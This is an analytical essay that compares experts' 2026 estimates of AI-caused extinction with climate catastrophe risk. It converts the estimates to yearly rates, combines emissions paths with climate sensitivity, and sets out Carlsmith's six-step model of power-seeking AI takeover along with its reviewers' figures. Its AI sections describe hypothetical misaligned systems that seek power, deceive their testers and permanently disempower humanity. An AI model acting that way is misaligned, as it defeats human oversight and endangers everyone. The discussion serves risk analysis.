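On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation on X and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views, according to *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026). Zeteo, a news site, listed nine AI researchers and executives, including Coxon, who gave warnings within about three days. Several of them, along with other researchers, gave probabilities that autumn. One of the nine, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, put the chance that everyone dies at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026).

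| Who | Probability | Outcome | Horizon | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None stated |
| Turner | 1 in 3 | AI kills humanity | Ten years | None stated |
| Jurkovic | About 50% | Humanity destroyed or disempowered | End of 2030 | No substantial, deliberate slowdown |
| Irving | About 50% | Everyone dies | None stated | None stated |
| Williams | 70% (unconfirmed) | Extinction | Three years | No regulation or slowdown (unconfirmed) |
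| Christiano | About 50% | AI takeover | None stated | Developers build AI as fast as they can |
| Christiano | About 20% | AI ends normal life, by death, enslavement or collateral damage | One year | None stated |

Hubinger's figure comes from a post on X in support of Coxon: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Other writers soon changed it. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted the post correctly but then restated it as a chance that AI destroys humanity "by 2030". From September 2026 to the end of 2030 is about 4.3 years, so a 10% chance implies a rate of about 2.45% a year, compared with 1.05% over a decade. If "by 2030" means before that year begins, the rate is roughly three times the original.

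The slip may have come from Coxon's claim, in a thread, that people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* puts that phrase right next to Hubinger's "the next decade". Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, made the opposite mistake and extended the period in Coxon's warning by six years. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, added the condition "without proper safeguards", which Hubinger's sentence does not include.

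At a summit held by the Indian broadcaster NDTV on 23 October, Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years at roughly one in three. EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) traces the estimate to the recording of the event and adds that he called it an intuitive judgement. In a *Guardian* essay in September, Turner had given the same rough figure for an AI takeover, with no deadline. A takeover is the broader outcome, because an AI could take over without killing everyone, or take over after 2036. The two probabilities can be exactly equal only if he expects any takeover to be both soon and deadly, so "one in three" is more likely a round number.

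Nikola Jurkovic works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. He published his estimate on X on 26 November in a Thanksgiving letter to his family. *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the letter. Jurkovic also gave a 5–20% chance that people will be unable to celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027 because AI has either taken over or badly disrupted everyday life. If the risk of a takeover were constant and reached 50% by the end of 2030, it would reach 17% by the end of 2027. Since his 5–20% also includes disruption without a takeover, he probably expects the danger of a takeover to rise over the period.

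Irving published his estimate in *Time* on 3 October. He wrote that what people do over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, but he didn't say when the deaths would come. This way of dating the risk is similar to Ord's for a climate catastrophe, and it suits a step risk, which humanity either survives or doesn't.

The 70% figure for Marcus Williams, who works on safety oversight at OpenAI, has the weakest support. *Rising concerns over advanced AI models and safety* (2026), from Mathrubhumi, a newspaper in the Indian state of Kerala, has a headline about an OpenAI safety expert who warns that humans could face extinction in three years. This supports the three-year period, but the 70% and its exact condition are unconfirmed, so neither should be used in a comparison.

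Converting these estimates to yearly chances, assuming a constant rate, widens the gap between the highest and lowest from a factor of seven at most to about thirty. Hubinger's figure becomes just over 1% a year, Turner's 4%, Jurkovic's nearly 16% and Williams's 33%. Gowers remarks that in some circles a 30% chance of extinction within five years is not an extreme view. That is about 7% a year, between Turner's figure and Jurkovic's.

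Many well-known estimates have no deadline. Shendruk lists the p(doom) of several prominent people, including 10–25% for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and over 95% for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, but her list has no column for a period or a condition. The title of Yudkowsky's best-known book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes his condition. Without a deadline, the chance of extinction from all causes approaches certainty, since no species lasts forever. ControlAI's *AI Industry Leaders* quotes Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, making this point in reply to a question about extinction from AI. He says that humans will probably die out eventually, and that this is very different from dying out within a year of human-level AI.

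The period in Legg's estimate, "within a year of something like human level AI", starts when that AI arrives, whenever that is. Paul Christiano, who used to lead a safety team at OpenAI, gave a similar estimate in 2023, putting the chance of doom "shortly after" human-level AI at up to 50-50 (Fortune, 2023). Converting such an estimate into the chance of doom by a calendar date also requires the probability that human-level AI arrives by then. If there were a 60% chance of human-level AI by some year, and a 50% chance of doom shortly after it arrived, the chance of doom by about that year would be 30%.

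### Estimates with and without a response

*OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes two new estimates that Christiano gave in a Toronto lecture in November 2026, two months after he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. He would expect "something like a coin flip of an AI takeover" if developers took the fastest and easiest route. "Overall", he saw perhaps a 20% chance that within a year AI would prevent people from living normally, by killing them, enslaving them or causing collateral damage.

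The coin-flip estimate has no deadline and the 20% covers a wider set of harms, so the 30-point difference between them doesn't measure the value of caution. Wilkins conflates the two in his opening sentence, which describes a coin toss over "the next year or so". He also writes that Christiano expects AI accidents to become the most likely cause of death within months. Christiano actually said that an AI accident is the most likely reason most people in the room will die, which could happen at any time in their lives. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, reports that Christiano suggested AI may try to take over within three years.

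Christiano's estimate of even odds assumes business as usual, meaning that nobody does anything more about the danger. Jurkovic's estimate is similar because it assumes no deliberate slowdown. Ord's 1 in 10 is an all-things-considered estimate, which already allows for the ways people might respond. McAleese thinks the probability would be far higher than 10% without any work on AI safety.

Converting one kind into the other requires the chance of a response, $q$, and the risk that remains if it happens:

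$$P = q\,P_{\text{response}} + (1-q)\,P_{\text{no response}}$$

Suppose Jurkovic is right that the risk is 50% without a slowdown. If a slowdown has a 40% chance of happening and would cut the risk to 10%, the overall risk is 34%. Even a slowdown that removed the danger completely would need an 80% chance of happening to bring the overall risk down to 10%. So if Jurkovic gave an overall estimate, it would probably still be much higher than Ord's, and for a far shorter period, but the gap would be smaller than the one between the raw figures.

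The condition also makes such a forecast harder to check. Jurkovic wrote the letter partly to bring about a slowdown in AI. If governments do slow AI down and nothing terrible happens by 2031, nobody will know whether his forecast for a world without a slowdown was right.

It isn't always clear which kind of estimate someone is giving. Turner said his one-in-three estimate "depends on what we do next", which could mean that he averaged over the possible responses or that he was warning about the present course. Irving says that human actions affect the odds and calls for a pause in AI development, but doesn't say how likely he thinks a pause is.

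Someone deciding how much to save for retirement needs the overall probability, while someone deciding whether to campaign for a slowdown needs to know the risk with and without one. The expert panel of Saeri and colleagues gave both. A chart in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) shows only the panel's business-as-usual figures, though its description says that they assume the current path.

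### Matching the conditions to climate scenarios

Climate projections are usually conditional too, because each one assumes a particular path of emissions. Writers have often used "business as usual" for the highest of the standard paths, which assumes a huge expansion of coal, but actual emissions have been well below it. In climate research the phrase may therefore describe a future that the world has already moved away from, while in AI estimates it usually means that the present race continues. Comparing estimates that use the phrase in these two ways would exaggerate the climate risk.

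An example with invented numbers shows by how much. The last column multiplies the two before it.

| Emissions path | Chance of this path | Chance of catastrophe on this path | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Middle | 60% | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| Low | 35% | 0.01% | 0.0035% |

The overall risk is about 0.11%, so quoting the 1% from the high path would overstate it about ninefold. The high path is unlikely, but it accounts for nearly half of the overall risk, so ignoring it would also be a mistake. The overall risk is the right figure to compare with Ord's 1 in 10 for AI. Jurkovic's estimate is better compared with the risk on a path where governments add no new climate policies.

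Scientists seldom provide the weights in the second column, so whoever makes the comparison has to supply them. Weighting the paths equally would put the risk at 0.37%, more than three times the total here, because the high path would get a weight of one third instead of one twentieth.

The conditions attached to an estimate also affect the two risks on different timescales. A slowdown in AI development next year could change the danger before 2030, but temperatures over the next ten years will be almost the same on any plausible emissions path, so an estimate of climate risk for that period hardly depends on policy. A ten-year comparison would therefore make cutting emissions look nearly worthless, even though the carbon released in those years will keep warming the planet for centuries.

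## From emissions to catastrophe: the steps and their probabilities

Ord's three questions about climate change, on emissions, warming and damage, cover only part of the route to an existential catastrophe. The damage must also kill people on a vast scale or break down societies, and the survivors must then fail to recover. Each link has many possible outcomes, so the full calculation is a sum over emissions paths $e$ and levels of warming $w$:

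$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = \sum_{e}\sum_{w} P(e)\,P(w \mid e)\,P(\text{collapse} \mid w)\,P(\text{permanent} \mid \text{collapse}, w)$$

Most of the disagreement about the final probability comes from the last two terms, which very few researchers have tried to estimate.

### Where emissions are heading

Every year the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) compares what governments are doing about emissions with what they have promised. Its October 2026 report projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 on current policies and 2.6°C if countries keep their latest pledges, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who contributed to the report, writes that warming stays below 2.1°C in the most optimistic case, where countries also reach their net-zero targets. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) also projected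 2.8°C on current policies, but only 2.3–2.5°C under the pledges.

Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) puts warming under current policies at 2.7°C, with a range of 2.2°C to 3.4°C. Part of the small gap between this estimate and UNEP's is probably because warming has about a two-thirds chance of staying below UNEP's figures, so UNEP's middle estimate is slightly lower.

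Emissions are still at record levels. Their growth has slowed, though, from 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Five more years at the current level would add about 0.1°C to peak warming, according to UNEP's summary of its report, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). At that rate, going from 2.8°C to 4°C through emissions alone would take an extra 60 years' worth of today's emissions.

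That much extra carbon now looks unlikely, mainly because clean energy became cheap. The cost of building solar power fell by about 15% a year in the 2010s, while none of nearly 3,000 earlier model projections showed it falling by more than 6% a year. The designers of RCP8.5, the highest, coal-heavy path, meant it to represent the 90th percentile of futures without climate policy, not a central forecast, according to Hausfather's *An assessment of current policy scenarios over the 21st century*. Scientists' replacements for the old scenarios reach about 3.5°C by 2100, according to ScienceAlert's *Scientists rule out a worst case climate scenario*.

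Few researchers have estimated how likely each emissions path is. Venmans and Carr (2022) did so in *The unconditional probability distribution of future emissions and temperatures*, after reviewing energy forecasts, surveys of experts and the costs of cutting emissions. They gave the three highest of seven standard paths a combined probability of 15%. They acknowledge that this is an informed guess, since social science has no equivalent of the laws of physics. A government could also reverse its policies, as the United States has been doing.

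Climate scientists tend to expect more warming than the projections show. Hausfather cites a survey of IPCC authors in which 58% saw at least an even chance that warming would reach 3°C by 2100.

### How strongly the climate responds

The IPCC's *AR6 WGI Headline Statements* give 3°C as the best estimate of climate sensitivity. High values have always been harder to exclude than low ones, and the reason is a piece of arithmetic that Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker set out in the journal *Science* in 2007. If feedbacks such as extra water vapour supply a fraction $f$ of the final warming, and the rest is the 1.2°C that doubled carbon dioxide would cause alone, then the sensitivity is

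$$S = \frac{1.2}{1-f}$$

When $f$ is 0.6, the sensitivity is 3°C. Raising $f$ to 0.7 makes it 4°C, and raising $f$ to 0.8 makes it 6°C. A symmetric error in measuring the feedbacks therefore produces a range of temperatures with a long tail on the hot side.

Recent satellite evidence counts against low values of climate sensitivity. The Earth absorbs more energy from the sun than it sends back to space, and this imbalance has grown since 2001. Myhre, Hodnebrog and Loeb (2025), in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint*, found that climate models with low sensitivity fail to reproduce the trend. CICERO, Myhre's institute in Oslo, concludes under the same title that the lower half of the IPCC's range has become less likely.

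A team at ETH Zurich then tested climate models against both the temperature record and the energy imbalance. Its leader, Gergana Gyuleva, expects 25% more warming for any given emissions path, according to IntelliNews' *The world is on track to warm 25% more*. Earlier studies that used the temperature record suggested less warming than many models predict, but natural short-term climate swings had skewed their results.

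These results bear on Ord's 2024 view that an extreme response to carbon had become less plausible. The satellite evidence mainly rules out mild outcomes, and it doesn't make sensitivities of 6°C or 7°C likely. But it raises the middle of the range, and even a modest rise there can greatly increase the chance of passing a high threshold.

### The chance of 4°C or more

Many studies of severe impacts use 4°C as their bad case. Its probability depends on both emissions and climate sensitivity, which the table below roughly combines. The warming figures for 2081–2100 come from Venmans and Carr, who mostly use IPCC figures. The top three weights add up to Venmans and Carr's 15%, but the split among the paths is illustrative. The chance of 4°C on each path is calculated by assuming that outcomes above the best estimate, or below it for RCP8.5, follow half of a bell curve.

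| Emissions path | Weight | Warming, best estimate (5–95% range) | Chance of 4°C or more | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCP3.4 and lower | 50% | 2.2°C or less | Under 0.1% | About 0 |
| RCP4.5 (close to current policies) | 35% | 2.7°C (2.1–3.5) | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| RCP6.0 | 10% | 3.1°C (2.4–4.0) | 5% | 0.5% |
| RCP7.0 | 4% | 3.6°C (2.8–4.6) | 25% | 1.0% |
| RCP8.5 | 1% | 4.4°C (3.3–5.7) | 73% | 0.7% |
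| Total | 100% | | | About 2.4% |

If the world were certain to follow RCP4.5 and only the climate's response were uncertain, the chance of 4°C of warming would be 0.4%. If only emissions were uncertain, the chance would be 1%, because only RCP8.5 has a best estimate above 4°C. With both uncertain, the chance is 2.4%, which is more than the sum of the two, because somewhat high emissions and a somewhat sensitive climate can together cause 4°C of warming when neither would alone.

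The total is very sensitive to Gyuleva's 25%. Applying it only to warming beyond the 1.3°C reached by 2024 raises the chance of 4°C to about 8%, while applying it to all warming since pre-industrial times gives about 14%. Doubling the weight on the three highest paths, at the expense of the lowest, would also raise the total, from the original 2.4% to 4.6%.

A bell curve probably understates the chance of high warming. Warming can release carbon from soils and permafrost, and Hausfather notes that if these feedbacks are strong, the emissions of RCP4.5 could produce the carbon dioxide levels of RCP6.0. In the studies he reviewed, the upper limits for warming under current policies averaged 3.7°C and went as high as 4.4°C. He concludes that 4°C is hard to exclude, especially if emissions continue after 2100, when most model runs stop. A 2% to 10% chance of reaching 4°C this century seems reasonable,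 and the chance of eventually reaching it must be higher.

### Tipping points and the Atlantic circulation

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing by itself, even if warming stops. David Armstrong McKay and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Science* in 2022 and identified 16 such parts. They thought warming of 1.5°C to 2°C would probably commit the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets to collapse, thaw permafrost abruptly in places and kill most tropical coral reefs. The ice sheets would take centuries or longer to melt, which gives people time to move but also makes the loss nearly impossible to stop.

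The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation could change faster. This system of currents carries warm surface water north, where it cools, sinks and flows back at depth. Meltwater and rain make the northern ocean fresher and lighter, so less of it sinks. The same review put the threshold for collapse at about 4°C of warming, but the range of 1.4°C to 8°C is almost too wide to be useful.

Later studies disagree about when the circulation might collapse. In its last assessment, the IPCC had medium confidence that it would not collapse abruptly before 2100. In 2023 the Danish researchers Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used sea-surface temperatures to estimate a collapse around the middle of this century, possibly as early as 2025. Their method assumes that a single patch of ocean represents the whole circulation and that the circulation is approaching a particular kind of threshold. If either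 assumption is wrong, the estimated date is unreliable.

In 2025, Jonathan Baker of the UK's Met Office and colleagues simulated extreme warming and extreme meltwater in 34 climate models. The Atlantic overturning circulation weakened in all of them, but winds over the Southern Ocean kept some of it going. The same year, Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues examined the few models with runs extending well past 2100. The northern part of the circulation shut down in 70% of the high-emissions runs, 37% of the middle ones and 25% of the low ones, usually decades after the sinking of water had failed. A shallow remnant of the circulation can survive a northern shutdown, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

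Drijfhout's percentages are shares of a small set of model runs, and related models can share the same errors, so they are not probabilities in the sense that the IPCC's range for climate sensitivity is. As a rough guide, though, they imply a chance of more than a quarter that this century's emissions will eventually shut down the northern circulation, which is far higher than the chance of 4°C of warming by 2100.

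The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published modelling in 2021 in which a shutdown on top of 2.5°C of warming removed roughly half the land suitable for wheat and roughly half the land suitable for maize. Farmers would have decades to switch crops and regions, but whether they could switch fast enough depends as much on trade and politics as on climate.

### From damage to mass deaths

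Climate Action Tracker counts more than 50,000 heat deaths in Europe in the summer of 2026. The evidence on mortality is firmest for heat, because researchers can compare deaths on hot and ordinary days and project the difference forward.

In *The mortality cost of carbon* (*Nature Communications*, 2021), Daniel Bressler used such studies to estimate 83 million excess deaths by 2100 if warming reaches 4.1°C by then, and 9 million if emissions cuts hold it to 2.4°C. The larger number is about 1% of the people now alive, and a tenth of the 800 million deaths that many researchers set as the threshold for a global catastrophe. Bressler left out war, floods, infectious disease and failures of the food supply, so his estimate is closer to a lower bound than to a forecast of all deaths from warming.

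Food is where most of the larger estimates come from. In 2018 Michelle Tigchelaar and colleagues studied the four countries that export most of the world's maize. They estimated the chance that all four lose more than 10% of their harvest in the same year:

| Warming | Chance in any one year |
|---|---|
| Present climate | Almost zero |
| 2°C | 7% |
| 4°C | 86% |

The harvests fail together because the same warming affects all four countries. A country-by-country estimate misses these joint failures. However, the study measures losses against today's yields and holds farming methods fixed. Yields have risen for decades, and most maize feeds animals or makes fuel, so harvests could fall somewhat before people starved. A simultaneous loss of 10% would raise prices sharply and hurt the poorest importers, but it would fall far short of killing a tenth of humanity.

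Two publications give death tolls in the billions. For one of them, published in 2023, Cambridge engineer Catherine Richards and colleagues simulated "runaway" warming of 8–12°C or more and got about six billion deaths from starvation by 2100. They started from World3, the model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, and added detail about individual countries. Warming that extreme is unlikely, since even on RCP8.5 the IPCC gives only a 5% chance that warming exceeds 5.7°C by the end of the century. The simulation is useful for estimating what such warming would do, but the six billion figure is not a forecast because it leaves out the probabilities of the first two steps.

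The other is *Planetary Solvency*, which the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, a British professional body, published with the University of Exeter in January 2025. Actuaries help insurers stay solvent through rare disasters, and the report applies the same approach to society. It starts with the outcomes society could not tolerate, then assesses whether the present course makes them too likely. It warns that the world economy could lose half its output between 2070 and 2090. It associates warming of 2°C by 2050 with more than two billion deaths, and 3°C by 2050 with more than four billion.

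The IPCC's ranges indicate how likely the warming in those pairings is. For the years around 2050, 3°C is the 95th percentile on RCP8.5, so the case with four billion deaths is very improbable. But 2°C is the best estimate on RCP4.5, which is close to current policies. If the report's table were a forecast, that path would have about an even chance of killing a quarter of humanity. Bressler's estimate for a slightly warmer world at the end of the century is 9 million deaths, less than 1/200 as many.

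Missing cascades could explain some of that gap, but they seem unlikely to explain a factor of 200. The actuaries' death tolls are severity levels in a risk matrix and were not derived from a model of how people die, so they are better read as what the actuaries consider possible and intolerable.

### Does adding up the damage miss the worst of it?

Most estimates of climate damage assess heat, crops, coasts and disease separately and add up the results. Kemp and colleagues argue in *Climate Endgame* that this omits how one harm can cause or worsen another, as when a failed harvest brings down a government that would have organised relief. They also argue that researchers have neglected the hottest outcomes, citing a count which found that IPCC reports mention warming of 3°C or more less often than its likelihood warrants. If emissions are high and the population grows fast, two billion people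 could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with about 30 million today.

An invented example shows how much cascades could matter. Suppose that in a hot decade a global harvest failure, a major war and a collapse of public health each have a 10% chance. If they are independent, the chance of all three is 0.1%. If a harvest failure raises the chance of war to 40%, and the two together raise the chance of a health collapse to 50%, the chance of all three is 10% × 40% × 50%, or 2%. That is twenty times as likely, even though each danger looks much the same when studied alone.

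So the objection is sound, and estimates like Bressler's are probably too low. But it is much harder to turn the objection into a probability, and *Climate Endgame* doesn't give one. Links between systems can also damp a shock. Trade moves grain to where the harvest failed, governments release stocks, and high prices make people feed less grain to animals. In 2022 Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted exports from two of the world's largest grain exporters. Prices soared and hunger rose, but there was no global famine. No one has observed a shock several times larger that recurred every few years, and its effects might well be different.

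Cascades would have to multiply Bressler's figure by ten for the toll at about 4°C to reach 800 million. That doesn't seem outlandish, given what he left out, but it means the probability of a global climate catastrophe depends mainly on a multiplier that nobody has measured.

### Permanence, and the published estimates

Even six billion deaths would leave about as many people as were alive in the 1920s, when the world had railways and universities and would soon develop antibiotics. Mass death would become an existential catastrophe only if something stopped the survivors from rebuilding. We have no precedent for estimating how likely that is, because no global civilisation has ever collapsed.

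In *The Precipice*, Ord bases his estimate of 1 in 1,000 mostly on finding no convincing way for warming to make the planet unliveable. He argues that even after 20°C of warming, heat and humidity would stay survivable in many coastal and highland areas. Past climates were also far hotter than today's, usually without causing mass extinctions. He doesn't go lower than 1 in 1,000 because the warming might be extreme and scientists might have overlooked something.

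Halstead gives lower estimates in *Climate Change & Longtermism*. He built several models of direct extinction from warming and struggled to get the risk above 1 in 100,000. His best guess for the indirect risk, which includes political instability and conflict, is also about 1 in 100,000, and he found it hard to reach 1 in 1,000 on any assumptions he thought fair. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours also considers direct extinction extremely unlikely, and thinks most of the danger lies in how climate change might affect other risks, such as nuclear war.

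If the chance of 4°C or more of warming is 5%, and all the existential risk lies above that temperature, then Ord's estimate implies that such warming would permanently ruin humanity's future about one time in 50. Halstead's implies one time in 5,000. Climate science could not show which is right. The two estimates differ in their assumptions about how well people recover from disasters and how much to allow for the unknown.

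The low estimates are weakest where they infer that a catastrophe almost certainly won't happen because no one can describe how it would. The lack of a description is decent evidence when many capable people have searched for one, but Kemp and colleagues say that few have. A probability of 1 in 100,000 also leaves almost no room for error in the reasoning. If there were even a 1% chance that Halstead had misjudged how fragile societies are, and the true risk in that case were 1 in 100, that alone would contribute 1 in 10,000, ten times his best guess.

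Anyone who would put the risk far above Ord's estimate also needs a reason to think that a warmer, poorer world would be ruined permanently. Researchers have written much more about how societies collapse than about why the survivors would never recover.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, argued in 2009 that a small chance of disaster could outweigh everything else in an economic analysis of climate change. His "dismal theorem" is about probability distributions with fat tails, in which extreme outcomes become rare only slowly as they get worse. On a bell curve, an outcome at least eight standard deviations from the middle is about 50 billion times rarer than one at least four away. On one common fat-tailed curve, Student's t with three degrees of freedom, an outcome at least eight units from the middle is only seven times rarer than one at least four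 away.

The argument runs as follows.

1. Economists often write the worth of an extra unit of consumption as $C^{-\eta}$, where $C$ is consumption and $\eta$ is the same quantity as in the discount-rate formula. With $\eta = 2$, halving someone's consumption makes the next unit worth four times as much.
2. The amount of present consumption worth giving up for one guaranteed extra unit in the future is then $\beta\,E[e^{-\eta Y}]$, where $Y$ is the logarithm of future consumption divided by present consumption and $\beta$ is a discount for time. Disasters are large negative values of $Y$.
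3. If $Y$ follows a bell curve with a known spread, this average is finite, because disasters become rare faster than their cost grows.
4. Nobody knows the spread. People have to estimate it from limited experience, and a bell curve with an uncertain spread turns into a fat-tailed curve like Student's t.
5. On that curve, the cost of a disaster grows exponentially while its probability shrinks only as a power. The average is infinite, and society should apparently give up almost everything to secure one unit of consumption in the worst case.

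Weitzman didn't take the infinity literally. He made the answer finite by limiting the loss, based on how much people would pay to avoid the end of civilisation. But the answer then depends heavily on the limit, and nobody has good evidence about where it lies. He concluded that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis of climate change may mostly reflect what the analyst assumed about the tail, even though its results look precise.

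William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implies that people would pay any price to remove even a tiny chance of extinction, but they don't do this for asteroids. Nordhaus also tested extreme assumptions in DICE, his model of the climate and the economy. He found a catastrophe only when the climate was very sensitive, damage rose very steeply with temperature and governments failed to react. People would see the first signs of trouble and could respond, a possibility the theorem leaves out.

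His reply answers the infinite result better than it answers the worry behind it. Because the damage lags so far behind the emissions, governments might recognise an extreme case only after it had become very hard to reverse. Very high climate sensitivities do look less likely now than when they argued. Weitzman put the chance of a sensitivity above 7°C at about 5%, whereas the IPCC now gives about the same chance to a sensitivity above 5°C.

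Weitzman's 2009 paper compares climate change with about half a dozen other risks that might be as bad in the worst case, including pandemics, asteroids, nuclear proliferation, nanotechnology and runaway computer systems. He accepted that each might deserve its own analysis. He thought climate change was the most serious, but admitted that this was little more than intuition. He explained his reasons for only two of these comparisons, those with genetically modified crops and asteroids, and said nothing more about runaway computer systems. His theorem can't be used to rank the risks, because it gives the same infinite answer for any risk with a fat enough tail.

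## From advanced AI to catastrophe: the steps and their probabilities

Researchers also break an AI catastrophe into conditional steps, but they have less data than climate scientists, who can measure emissions and temperatures. Nearly every number in an AI chain is somebody's judgement. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a workshop on the subject, describes most work on catastrophic AI risk as qualitative and notes that people dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the values used in them.

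### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known chain of steps with a probability for each is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote while working for Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. Carlsmith considers AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. They make plans and carry them out. They also model the world accurately enough to predict what gaining power over people would achieve.

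He worries that because power helps with almost any goal, a capable system with the wrong goals may try to gain it. He contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't work against the people cleaning it up.

| Step | What has to happen by 2070, given the steps above | Carlsmith's probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
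| Incentives | People have strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment | Systems that avoid seeking power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that seek it but still look worth deploying | 40% | 21% |
| Damage | Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Takeover | This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
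| Catastrophe | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith was least sure about alignment. He expected it to be very hard to build a system that behaves well in every possible situation, but a real system has to behave well only in the situations it encounters. He also thought ordinary testing would catch many problems unless a system actively deceived its testers, which he saw as a fairly specific behaviour. But he thought competition might push some developers to deploy systems they knew were questionable.

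He put the probability of damage at only 65% because he expected "warning shots", smaller failures that would give people a chance to react. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so damage on that scale is still very far from a takeover. He thought the world might respond effectively to a disaster that large, but that this was "far from certain".

Carlsmith was unsure of these numbers. His total was about 1% when he used low estimates for every step and about 40% when he used high ones, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised his central estimate to more than 10%, but didn't give new figures for the steps.

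### How other people filled in the chain

Open Philanthropy asked about a dozen people to review the report and give their own probabilities, which appear in Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked 21 superforecasters the same questions. These figures date from 2021 to 2023, so they are now useful mainly for showing where people disagree. The table gives a selection, in percent.

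| Reviewer | Timing | Incentives | Alignment | Damage | Takeover | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Ben Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | None given | 2 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |
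| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

The highest estimate came from Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he called 5% "much too low" and gave a figure above 77%. That is almost four million times the estimate of the philosopher Thorstad, who had read the same report but thought it very unlikely that alignment would be so hard or that humanity would lose power permanently.

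The superforecasters' probabilities for the early steps (timing, incentives and alignment) multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. Including the damage step brings the totals close together, at about 10% for the superforecasters and 13.5% for Carlsmith. They disagree most about what happens after misaligned AI has done a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith's numbers imply a 38% chance that existential catastrophe follows, while the superforecasters' imply 2%.

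The main disagreement is about whether people would regain control after a disaster. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another reviewer, thought they probably would, because there would be many competing AI systems, some of them helping humans, and because governments could restrict access to computing power. Soares expected governments and companies to respond badly even to clear warnings. There is little evidence for either view, because no such disaster has happened.

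Part of the gap also reflects a difference in values. The superforecasters gave only 40% to the catastrophe step, the claim that permanent disempowerment would ruin the future, and skill at forecasting elections or wars helps little in judging that. Carlsmith moved only slightly towards their numbers because their written arguments had not persuaded him and he was unsure how far to trust their record when it came to questions that run for decades.

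### Ord's two steps

Ord gets his 10% from a much shorter chain, multiplying a 50% chance of AI more capable than humanity by a 20% chance that humanity then loses control. He took the 50% from the general view of AI experts that machines might outperform people at almost every task within a hundred years. The 20% is his own judgement. He reasons that humans control the planet because of their mental abilities, so machines with greater abilities might take control from them, and that giving machines the right goals looks hard.

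Carlsmith calls this kind of argument suggestive but "far from airtight". He points out that chimpanzees are cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. And people can shape the AI systems they build, whereas chimpanzees could not shape how humans evolved.

Carlsmith's steps after the one on timing multiply to about 8%, compared with Ord's 20%. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because Ord assumes more capable machines and allows about fifty more years for things to go wrong. Ord also uses fewer steps, so a reader who thinks 20% is too high can't tell whether Ord expects alignment to fail often or expects people to respond badly when it does.

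Ord didn't regard a sceptic's estimate of 1% as very far from his own 10%. In terms of evidence this is fair, because moving from 1% to 10% takes evidence that is eleven times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, which is strong but not extraordinary. Moving from Thorstad's figure to 10% would take evidence with a ratio of about half a million.

### Why long chains tend to give low totals

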